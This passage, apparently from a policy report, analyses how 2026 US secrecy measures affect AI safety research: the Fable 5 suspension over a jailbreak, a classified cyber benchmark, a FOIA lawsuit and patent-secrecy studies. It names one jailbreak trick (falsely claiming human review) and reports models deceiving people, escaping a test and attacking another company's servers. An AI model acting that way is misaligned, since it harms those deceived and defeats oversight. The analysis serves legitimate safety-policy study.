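The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

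In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. It later reported that three other models, including the openly available Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

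If those tests were sound, the Amazon researchers had found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but one that gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Even though it considered the gap minor, it trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The public learned of that judgement from Anthropic, at a time when the administration had told CAISI to pause its own public reports.

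*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never publicly explained the order. It is therefore unclear what harm officials expected, or why they did not restrict other models that could apparently do the same things. Lutnick's letter of 26 June referred to "appropriate safeguards" without giving a standard that another developer could follow.

Other concerns may have contributed to the order. Semafor reported that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in February. The government has not confirmed either explanation, and the Amazon report remains the best-supported trigger.

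### When a finding leads to control of the model

The Amazon researchers' finding contributed to a worldwide shutdown, even though the flaw may have been minor. Fear of causing another shutdown might make researchers who depend on a model hesitate to tell officials about a weakness in it, and might lead developers to write stricter confidentiality terms for outside testers. There is no clear evidence that either happened after June. Anthropic instead launched a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

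Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that developers and governments could agree on which jailbreaks needed an urgent response. The draft has four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

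The fourth criterion could discourage publication. A technique scores higher if it is already widely known and available online, so publishing a jailbreak raises its severity score. That is sensible for deciding how quickly to repair a model. But if officials used the same scale to decide when to restrict a model, publishing a finding could make a shutdown more likely.

### Foreign researchers and the ability to check a result

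Anthropic's argument that the bypass was minor depended on comparing Fable 5 with other models. During the suspension, outside researchers could test the other models but not Fable 5. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. With a reliable identity check, the company could have kept serving Americans while foreign researchers still had no access.

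Rozenshtein warned that a control on the models could exclude some of the people needed to fix them, since many of Anthropic's researchers are foreign nationals. The 26 June exemption removed this obstacle for the company's staff working on Mythos 5, but not for independent researchers abroad.

The order's wording also covered foreign government testers. The Stack reported that, days earlier, the head of the British AI Security Institute's red team had described substantial progress towards a general bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Nothing public links that work to the order, and it is unclear whether the institute kept any access during the suspension.

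Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the United States acted without published criteria and initially made no exception for allies. They focus mainly on countries that rely on American models for cyber defence, but a foreign safety institute has the same problem. It can agree a testing plan with a developer and still lose access to the model because of an American official's decision.

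A developer can also withhold a model from foreign testers without an order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, two months after the June order ended. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* summarises a Financial Times story, which reported that Anthropic had declined to give the British institute the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations received it.

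### Control of a model and control of a paper

Lutnick restricted access to two models but did not restrict the publication of research about them. The regulation he cited applies only to items subject to the export rules, which generally exclude published information. A foreign researcher without access to Fable 5 could therefore still read and cite a published paper on the model's safeguards and criticise the paper's reasoning, but could not repeat its experiments.

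Unpublished material, such as working prompts that a team holds back, has less protection. Under Rozenshtein's argument about outputs, the export rules could apply to some transcripts of the model's outputs, although the research exemption might still cover those the team intended to publish.

### Whether the order interrupted research

There appears to be no public account of the suspension interrupting a safety project. The best evidence on its practical effects concerns programming. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 before the order with 8,908 who used only Opus 4.8. Hua measured how often projects accepted the developers' proposed code changes within seven days. The study found no clear effect from access to Fable 5, with an estimated increase of 1.4 percentage points in the acceptance rate (95 per cent confidence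 interval −1.4 to +4.3).

The measure could easily have missed a difference, because projects accepted almost all the changes and whoever wrote a change usually approved it. The result is also weak evidence about safety research. A programmer who loses access to Fable 5 can switch to Opus 4.8 and finish the same task, but someone studying Fable 5's safeguards has no substitute.

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few outside teams could have got far in studying it. Government testing evidently continued, since CAISI examined the new classifier before the order ended. Anthropic's foreign employees were the most likely to have lost research time, because the order barred them from Mythos 5 for two weeks. Anthropic has not said how much of their work stopped.

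## June–December 2026: The classified benchmark and the lawsuit over the testing framework

When the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, other officials were already working on a broader system for testing new models. Ten days earlier, in Executive Order 14409, President Trump had given them 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. He had also told them to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Both instructions are in section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

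The voluntary approach was a compromise. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some people wanted mandatory testing, but David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, secured a voluntary framework, a shorter testing period of 30 days and a promise that the order would apply only to advanced models.

### What section 3 requires

Subsection (a) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop "a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. This one measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that reaches the threshold score becomes a covered frontier model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is also classified.

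The NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Grammatically, the word seems to refer to the choice of threshold. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, takes it to include the decision on each model as well. That is probably right in practice, because the order names nobody else to decide on each model.

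The order gives no role to CAISI, which had been testing models for the government, although the director of its parent agency, NIST, is among the officials consulted. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that CAISI was told to take down its May announcement of new testing agreements while the White House was working on the order. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of that work the public should see.

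Subsection (a) also provides for "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This is the only mention of researchers in section 3. Officials decide what is appropriate, and the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. If an assessment stays classified, only researchers with a clearance can receive it, and they cannot publish it. To share it with anyone else, officials would have to prepare an unclassified version.

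Under the voluntary framework in subsection (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give officials access to it, and help them choose the trusted partners who will get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports often say the 30 days come before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so an outside researcher could wait much longer than a month.

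The government's access is subject to confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements. These seem intended to protect developers from leaks, but they could also keep a safety finding secret without anyone classifying it. For example, if the agreement treated all test results as the developer's confidential information, a government tester who noticed that an unreleased model lied about its own actions could not publish the finding, even if it had nothing to do with national security.

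Subsection (c) bars reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new AI models. It protects the release of models but does not mention papers about them. It also limits only section 3, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic ten days later. That episode makes the framework harder to see as purely voluntary, because developers now know that officials have other ways to restrict a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, suggested that they consider how the Anthropic suspension might affect companies' compliance.

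### How a rule about hacking could reach alignment findings

As written, section 3 concerns cyber capability and does not classify evidence that a model deceives its testers, or methods for detecting deception. A model that constantly deceived its testers but could not hack would not be a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, towards security against threats such as cyber attacks.

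The order could still affect alignment research through derivative classification, the rule that a document restating classified information carries the same marking. If a paper described a task from the NSA's benchmark, gave a model's score on it or revealed the threshold, those passages could become classified, even if the paper was mainly about something else.

Hacking tests often reveal misbehaviour by AI models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sent deceptive emails. The institute could tell the public about this because it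 controlled the tests.

If the same thing had happened during the NSA's benchmark, the logs proving the deception would probably have shown what the model was trying to attack and how, even though the deception itself would not have been a cyber capability. An author might have got permission to publish a sentence saying that the model had deceived people, but without the logs, other researchers could not have checked the claim or looked for the cause.

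A list of covered models might also be sensitive. Suppose officials had designated Anthropic's Mythos Preview but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored lower on CAISI's public test of attacks on the Chrome browser. If the public and classified tests gave similar results, a reader of the list could guess that the threshold lay between the two models' scores. The classification rules would not cover a guess that an independent researcher made from public information, because the government would not own or control the analysis. A developer's employee who had learned of a designation under a nondisclosure agreement would have much less freedom to publish the same guess.

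Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by repeating an experiment with public tasks. For example, they may be able to use ordinary programming puzzles to show that a model hides its abilities when it recognises a test. But they need access to the model, which outsiders may not have until long after the government's testers have seen the behaviour. The repeated experiment also would not show whether the model had hidden its abilities from the NSA, which might be the more urgent question.

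### The framework that only companies have seen

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been "complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official said the contents were unclassified but would not describe them, explaining that unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House the next day to go through the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that the White House declined to comment. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) found no clear reason for the secrecy.

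Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited several people briefed on the meetings as saying that the framework defined a covered model as one that was closed, had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks. The framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. This definition may be broader than the executive order, which mentions only cyber capability, because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons and, read loosely enough, a tendency to escape human control.

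During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Axios added that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule could reduce the risk that a company uses a dangerous model internally before anyone has tested it. It could also keep the company's alignment researchers from looking for problems in the last weeks before release, when the model would be close to its final version. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The effect on safety research would depend largely on whether the framework made an exception for it, and none of the leaks mentioned one.

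The framework excluded open models and ruled out any interpretation that would restrict them after release. This helps independent alignment researchers, many of whom rely on models they can download and inspect. The exclusion may not last, however, because officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

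On 9 September, the policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent the president a joint letter asking the White House to publish the framework. Gold (2026) counted more than two dozen signatories from the left and right in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would matter to the British institute, which by then had reportedly failed to get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing.

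### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Act lets anyone request federal records, which an agency must release unless one of nine exemptions applies. The group wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It also asked for the names of the participants, the legal authority for the scheme and similar details of GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

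The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The Treasury and the export bureau missed the ten-day legal deadline for answering the request for faster processing. The group sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the group wants only the unclassified rules around the classified benchmarks and thresholds, not the benchmarks or thresholds themselves. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the executive order classifies the benchmarking and nothing else in section 3. The group asked the judge to order the agencies to produce the records by 30 September, because new models were going through the review every few weeks and later disclosure would come too late to influence decisions about them.

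The first records arrived within two weeks. The group gave a copy to the commentator Gary Marcus, who described them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Nearly all of the 132 pages were blanked out. Marcus learned almost nothing from them except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

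On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories of records. The government responded to the narrower request on 30 October with a letter and a Vaughn index, which describes each record an agency has withheld and gives the reason. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of both documents by the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the government withheld all 30 records it found, a total of 60 pages.

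| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The dates show that officials were approving trusted partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The index lists nothing described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

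### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 protects national security information only if officials have properly classified it. By claiming the exemption for the framework, the government asserted that at least part of the document was classified, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been speaking loosely, or an agency may have classified the framework later. President Obama's 2009 order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a record, if a senior official directs it document by document. In that case, the framework would have been unclassified when the White House went through it with a group of companies.

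The letter said that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase does not match any of the three classification levels, the highest of which requires "exceptionally grave damage". It may only be careless drafting, but it leaves unclear which level the government was claiming.

Of the four claims, this one matters most to researchers. If only the benchmark is classified, a researcher who gets access to a model through the framework can still describe the conditions of that access. If the framework is classified too, derivative classification could apply to a methods section that restated its rules on who may use a model, for how long and under what supervision. Readers would then struggle to judge how independent the research was.

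Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires an agency to withhold. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with officials. The Act fits a company's report of an attack much better than it fits rules that the government wrote and showed to companies.

Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. The government said it had derived the lists of trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. This is probably its best argument for withholding names, because a company's customer list is valuable to its competitors. This argument would not justify withholding the criteria officials used to choose among those customers.

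Exemption 5 covers internal advice, including communications with the president, discussions before a decision and lawyers' advice to their clients. The draft executive order fits this exemption well because it includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government also identified this draft as the record on the scheme's legal authority, so the public still cannot read the legal reasoning behind the scheme.

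The exemption is a weaker basis for withholding the framework itself. Courts generally do not let agencies withhold a policy they have adopted by calling it part of an internal discussion, and officials had said in August that the framework was complete. The separate privilege for presidential communications might still protect it.

FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government said that none of the 60 pages contained such a part. A judge can test that claim by reading the records in private, but no judge appears to have ruled on the exemptions by early December.

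### Whether the test standards should be secret

The administration has published almost no argument for keeping the standards secret beyond the letter's general claims of harm. There are good reasons to hide the test questions. Developers who saw them could train a model to do well or badly on those tasks, and the score would no longer show what the model could do in a real attack. Some tasks might contain working attacks or reveal which software flaws the NSA knows about. Publishing the threshold could also help a developer avoid review by keeping a model's score just below it.

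These reasons apply much less to the testing procedure. In its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI published methods and scores for some tests but kept the questions private. The NSA could similarly explain how it gives a model tools, how many attempts it allows and how it checks for cheating.

Hendrix (2026), in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, went further by summarising for the court an article arguing that the benefits of trusted public standards outweigh the risk of disclosure to adversaries. This is harder to accept for a task built around an attack that nobody can yet block, though it may be true of most tests.

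Liu's main criticism is that the NSA's director both sets and applies the standard, and no outside expert can catch mistakes. Liu therefore proposes independent assessors. Such mistakes do happen. The British institute used an impossible cyber test, which makes a model look less capable than it is, and there was cheating on CAISI's tests, which makes a model look more capable if it goes undetected. Both institutes disclosed their problems, so other testers could check their own work for the same faults.

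The NSA has its own specialists, and the order requires the agency's director to consult other officials. Developers may also see their own models' results and can compare them with their internal tests. But a developer that wants to avoid a review has a reason to complain only about errors that make its model look too dangerous. Nobody outside the government has both the access and a comparable reason to find errors that make a model look safe.

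In its complaint, Protect Democracy cites a recent accident to argue that safety research depends on disclosure. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had gone wrong. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

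The complaint argues that outside evaluators cannot tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure, or whether the fixes they are developing conflict with secret federal requirements. This probably overstates the damage, since researchers can study why agents coordinate without knowing what the NSA measures. But they may waste effort on problems the government already tests for, or wrongly assume it tests for problems it ignores. The accident also illustrates how derivative classification could restrict publication. According to Nolan's account of a talk by OpenAI's researchers, the agents had been working on security tasks. If those tasks had come from a classified benchmark, the investigators could not have freely published what they found in the transcripts.

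Other critics worry more about power than about research. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge and has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led system. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* objects that the leaked contents seem to omit many core safety concerns.

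The administration does not appear to have published a reply to Liu or to the joint letter. Its closest answer to the accusation of licensing is subsection (c), which disclaims any mandatory scheme but does not address the secrecy.

On 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force and the leaders of AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal, which may bring some outside scrutiny, is for the companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. It is unclear whether the accord replaces the August framework, adds to it or is separate from it, and whether the auditors will see the NSA's results. If they do, secrecy rules could limit what they publish. Otherwise, they will be unable to check the results for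 mistakes.

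## What secrecy would do to open alignment research

No one appears to have studied how secrecy affects alignment research, a young field whose researchers mostly publish their work. But economists have measured what happened on three occasions when inventors or scientists could no longer see other people's work.

### What economists have measured

During the Second World War the US Patent Office put about 11,200 patent applications under secrecy orders, roughly one in 25 filed. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once, so an application from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy. Gross found 8,475 of the applications in archives and compared those that later became patents with open patents of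 the same technical class and filing year.

Relative to comparable open patents, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely than those from 1940 to be cited later, and they received about 1.65 times as many citations. The gap appeared in patents that other people filed three or four years later, then faded. A round of work that would have built on the secret inventions never happened, though inventors apparently did not forget them permanently.

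Gross detected this effect only among patents whose owners had no contract with the government's wartime research office. This may be because contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with reliable people.

Firms that received many secrecy orders also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and they were still avoiding those fields in 1960. Small firms and firms without a research contract reacted most. Gross cannot be sure whether the firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents, but he suspects they stopped inventing, because large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

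The peacetime evidence points the same way. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studies secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Because secret inventions can't be cited, it looks at citations to the older patents they built on. It compares 505 of these with 1,244 similar patents whose successors stayed open. The two groups had received the same number of citations before the secrecy orders, so if secrecy did no damage, both should have kept collecting them at the same rate.

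Where a secrecy order lasted at least three years, the older patent received 1.35 fewer citations while the order was in force, which de Rassenfosse and colleagues report as a fall of 41 per cent. Five years after the secret patent was published, the shortfall was 45 per cent. Both percentages are relative to the average for the two groups combined. Relative to the open group alone, which averaged 3.72 citations, the fall during secrecy is about 36 per cent. A statistical model designed for counts gives 29 per cent, and a measure based on the textual similarity of later patents gives about 24 per cent. The loss was probably between a quarter and two fifths.

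Citations from outsiders again fell the most. Calculated the same way as the 41 per cent figure, the drop was about 72 per cent for organisations without defence research contracts and about 27 per cent for defence contractors.

The third case concerns basic science. When war broke out in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany and its allies largely stopped receiving each other's journals, and an Allied boycott prolonged the split after the war. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses records of the world's university professors and the contents of 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of scientists' citations going to recent work from the other side fell by about 85 per cent relative to work from their own country. Citations to the other side's pre-war papers fell much less, which suggests that scientists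 had not seen the new work and were not just refusing to cite an enemy.

Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists in fields that had depended on the best foreign research with those in fields that had depended on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied on work from the other camp much more than American biologists had, and after 1914 their output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the most-cited 1 per cent of foreign papers lost at least twice as much as those who had depended on the top 3 or 5 per cent. In absolute terms, the most productive scientists lost far more than the rest.

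### How far the results carry over to AI

All three studies count lost follow-on work as a harm. If the finding is a jailbreak, though, some of that work would have been better attacks, which secrecy is meant to prevent. The percentages therefore indicate how strongly secrecy can suppress later work of every kind, but they don't measure the damage it would do to AI safety.

A secret invention is also harder to rediscover than most jailbreaks, because anyone with a subscription can look for weaknesses in a public model. Other people would therefore replace some of the research withheld by secrecy. They could not do this for an unreleased model, so the patent studies are a better guide to that case.

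De Rassenfosse and colleagues found that secrecy orders lasting less than a year had no detectable effect on later patents, but this does not show that short delays are harmless in AI. In the years they studied, the Patent Office published nothing until it granted the patent, which typically took 23 months, so a short order did not delay publication. AI researchers commonly put papers online as soon as they finish them, so an order lasting a few months would delay publication.

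The First World War cut scientists off from everything the other camp produced, which is more drastic than any secrecy rule officials have proposed for AI safety. A secrecy rule would remove only particular findings, but these would tend to concern the newest and most capable models. If alignment research resembles the sciences of 1914, losing a few such papers could matter more than losing many ordinary ones.

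The finding that secrecy harms insiders least seems the most likely to apply to alignment research. Government testers and developers' own staff would still see much of the withheld work, but university groups and small nonprofits, which produce a good deal of the field's independent criticism, would not.

### Which findings the rules can reach

Most of the legal routes to secrecy apply only under certain conditions. For example, ordinary classification and controlled unclassified information (CUI) require a link to the government, a secrecy order requires a patent application, and a nondisclosure agreement requires a signature. The table assumes that a finding meets those conditions and shows whether each route would cover its content.

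| | Dangerous capability | Weakness in safeguards | Misbehaviour, such as deception | Method of testing or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary classification** | Yes, for cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction | Yes, if it exposes a system relevant to security | Possibly, and more easily if the logs contain classified tasks | Possibly, if clearly related to national security |
| **Restricted Data** | Only nuclear details | Only nuclear details in the answers | No | Only nuclear details in the test questions |
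| **Secrecy order** | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| **Export rules** | Perhaps, for technical instructions in transcripts | Perhaps, for unpublished working prompts | Seldom | Yes, for some unpublished code and technical detail |
| **CUI** | Perhaps, for attacks on infrastructure | Yes, as a system vulnerability | Only if officials treat it as a vulnerability | Perhaps, for trade secrets or export-controlled detail |
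| **Nondisclosure agreement** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **What outsiders would lose** | Warning of which attacks to prepare for | The chance to check their own systems for the flaw | A reason to doubt the model's other test results | The means to check anyone's results |

Evidence of misbehaviour is the hardest kind of finding to restrict under public secrecy laws, but it is also the kind that developers have the strongest commercial reason to restrict through private agreements. Methods can be restricted in more ways than their harmless appearance suggests, because they involve code, patents and companies' technical secrets.

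### The university team's two findings

The American university team described at the start got access to an unreleased model through CAISI. The team found a jailbreak and also found that the model was more cautious when a prompt looked like a test.

Suppose the university pays for the work, the team writes its own prompts, and the access agreement lets it publish freely. The government could classify the findings only by making the weak argument that it gained control over them by arranging access. The work counts as fundamental research, so the team can post both findings. Any working prompts it leaves out might still be subject to export rules, though sharing them usually wouldn't require a licence.

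Now suppose CAISI commissions the study and lends the team classified prompts about attacks on power grids. The results would plausibly count as information produced for the government. If the team thinks the jailbreak needs classification, the team must report it and wait up to 30 days for a decision. An official could reasonably classify it.

The other finding would not help an attacker, but the evidence for it comes from comparing the model's answers to the classified prompts with its answers to ordinary ones. The team might be allowed to publish one sentence about the difference, but not the transcripts a sceptic would need to judge whether the model had recognised a test or had only reacted to talk of power grids. The team could repeat the comparison with harmless prompts if it still had access to the model.

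In a third version, nobody classifies anything, but the team has signed an agreement under which the developer must approve its papers. The developer can block publication of both findings without mentioning national security. The team also loses its fundamental research exemption because of the approval clause. If one member is a Chinese doctoral student, the others may need an export licence before they discuss some of the technical details with her. She might have to leave the project even though its results are unclassified.

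In each of the last two versions, the work was restricted because of the jailbreak, and the finding about tests was restricted along with it. Many alignment results come from experiments like this, in which researchers push a model towards something dangerous to see how it behaves.

### How a field would lose from secrecy

Small changes in wording can alter how a model behaves, so a single team's result may be an accident of its prompts. Other researchers normally check for this by rerunning the experiment with variations. If secrecy keeps them from seeing the prompts or using the model, they have to take the result on trust or ignore it, even when the claim is that a widely used system deceives people.

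Mistakes also last longer when research is secret. Cleared staff can review one another's work, but there are fewer of them than outside researchers, and they are likely to share training, tools and assumptions.

Secrecy makes researchers repeat work without knowing it. Two teams might each spend three months finding the same flaw in the same model. The repetition can be useful, because an independent discovery is good evidence that a flaw is real, but only if the teams learn of each other's results.

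Classification would also keep findings from anyone without a clearance, and most foreign researchers cannot get an American one. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's order on two Anthropic models briefly barred even the company's foreign staff from using them. The experience after 1914 suggests that the loss would fall heavily on the best researchers, who use the newest work most.

Self-censorship is harder to observe because it produces no refused manuscripts. The wartime firms that abandoned whole fields are the best evidence that people respond to secrecy by avoiding any work it might cover. Alignment researchers could do the same by studying only old, small models or choosing topics that no official would care about. Clear rules would limit this, because researchers drop permitted projects when they can't tell what is allowed. Counts of classified papers don't include the time lost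 this way.

Delay can do much of the damage of permanent secrecy. As a purely illustrative case, suppose a developer keeps a model in public service for nine months. Researchers find a problem at the end of the first month, and a review of their paper takes six months:

months of public use left = 9 − 1 − 6 = 2

Without the review, people would have known about the problem for the model's last eight months of use. The review cuts that to two months. If another team then needs three months to confirm the result, it will finish after the model is no longer in use. A 60-day review, the longest that the National Science Foundation could impose on Leonard Adleman's cryptography grant, would leave six months. If the next model has the same fault, the paper will still be useful, so this arithmetic is too pessimistic. But many more people will have relied on the model in the meantime, assuming it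 didn't have the fault.

### The case for withholding a finding

Some true information does more harm than good once it spreads. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) describes the ways this can happen. A "data hazard" comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An "attention hazard" arises when somebody points out which already public facts matter.

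These distinctions show when cutting details from a jailbreak paper would work. A long string of odd characters that disables a model's safeguards is a data hazard, and a paper can describe the weakness and leave out the string. Falsely claiming that a human has already reviewed a request, as government testers did with Anthropic's classifiers, is an idea hazard. Anyone who reads that sentence can try the trick, so the only choices are to publish it, delay it or keep it secret. An official announcement that a jailbreak from an obscure website works would create an attention hazard.

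Bostrom did not conclude that societies should restrict research widely. He listed damage to norms of honest inquiry as one hazard. People may stop respecting these norms once they make convenient exceptions to them.

Secrecy can also work, at least for a while. Gross traced technical words whose first use in the patent record was in the title of a secret wartime patent. Until the secrecy orders ended in 1945, these words were no more common in other patents or in books than other new words were. Their use then jumped. The policy evidently kept much of the technology out of public view while it was in force. Temporary secrecy is enough for a government that wants to protect defenders for a few months while they repair a system.

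Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have found the information anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. It also depends on whether a fix exists, how many people will work on finding one, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

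Computer security researchers usually favour disclosing software flaws after giving the manufacturer time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply adopting that conclusion. A software company can fix a flaw by sending out an update, but there is no equivalent way to improve the public's ability to recognise a fake video. When the weakness lies in people, institutions or biology, publication may help attackers immediately but defenders only slowly, if at all.

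### Testing the case on a jailbreak

A working jailbreak is a strong candidate for secrecy because someone who could never have found it can copy it from a paper and use it the same day, with almost no skill. If the model gives real help with a biological weapon, even a few more attackers are a serious danger.

Whether attackers would have found it anyway is less certain. Testers at the British institute took several hours to find a general jailbreak in one of the better-protected models, and a determined group could spend that long. Secrecy also protects very little when other available models can do what a jailbreak makes possible, as Anthropic said was true of the June jailbreak of Fable 5.

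If the model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can block the technique for every user with a single change. There is then good reason to withhold the working details until the fix is in place, but little reason to do so afterwards. Other developers should hear about the technique before the public does, since their models may have the same weakness.

Attackers can use a published jailbreak against an open model indefinitely, because nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded. But attackers can also remove an open model's safeguards by training it further, so publishing one more jailbreak may add little harm. The strongest case for long-term secrecy is therefore fairly narrow, covering only techniques that unlock a highly dangerous capability, work on models nobody can fix, and would be hard for others to find.

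### Testing it on evidence of deception

Suppose researchers find that a popular model lies to its testers about what it has done. An attacker gains little from knowing this. The defenders include everyone who relies on the model or its test results. Even though no repair exists, they can check the model's work, limit what it may do or choose another model. Judged by Shevlane and Dafoe's questions, publication looks clearly better.

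Researchers still have reasons to withhold parts of such a paper. If the model deceives people only when it meets a particular phrase, anyone who knows the phrase could use it against the model's users, so researchers should treat it like a jailbreak. A detailed recipe for making a model hide its abilities could help a developer cheat an inspector. Developers may also train later models on the published paper, and those models could learn what a test looks like.

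The last of these worries deserves more weight than it usually gets, since it applies to the research the field most needs. But it justifies keeping some test questions private, as CAISI already did with its capability tests, rather than hiding the fact that the model lied.

Officials might also fear that news of a finding would embarrass a company or reduce trust in American AI, but the executive order on classification forbids them from classifying it to prevent embarrassment. No such rule applies to developers that use nondisclosure agreements.

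### What companies already keep secret

The developers of the leading models decide who may study them before release, and much of what those people learn stays inside the company. It is fairer to compare government secrecy with these conditions than with a world in which everyone publishes everything.

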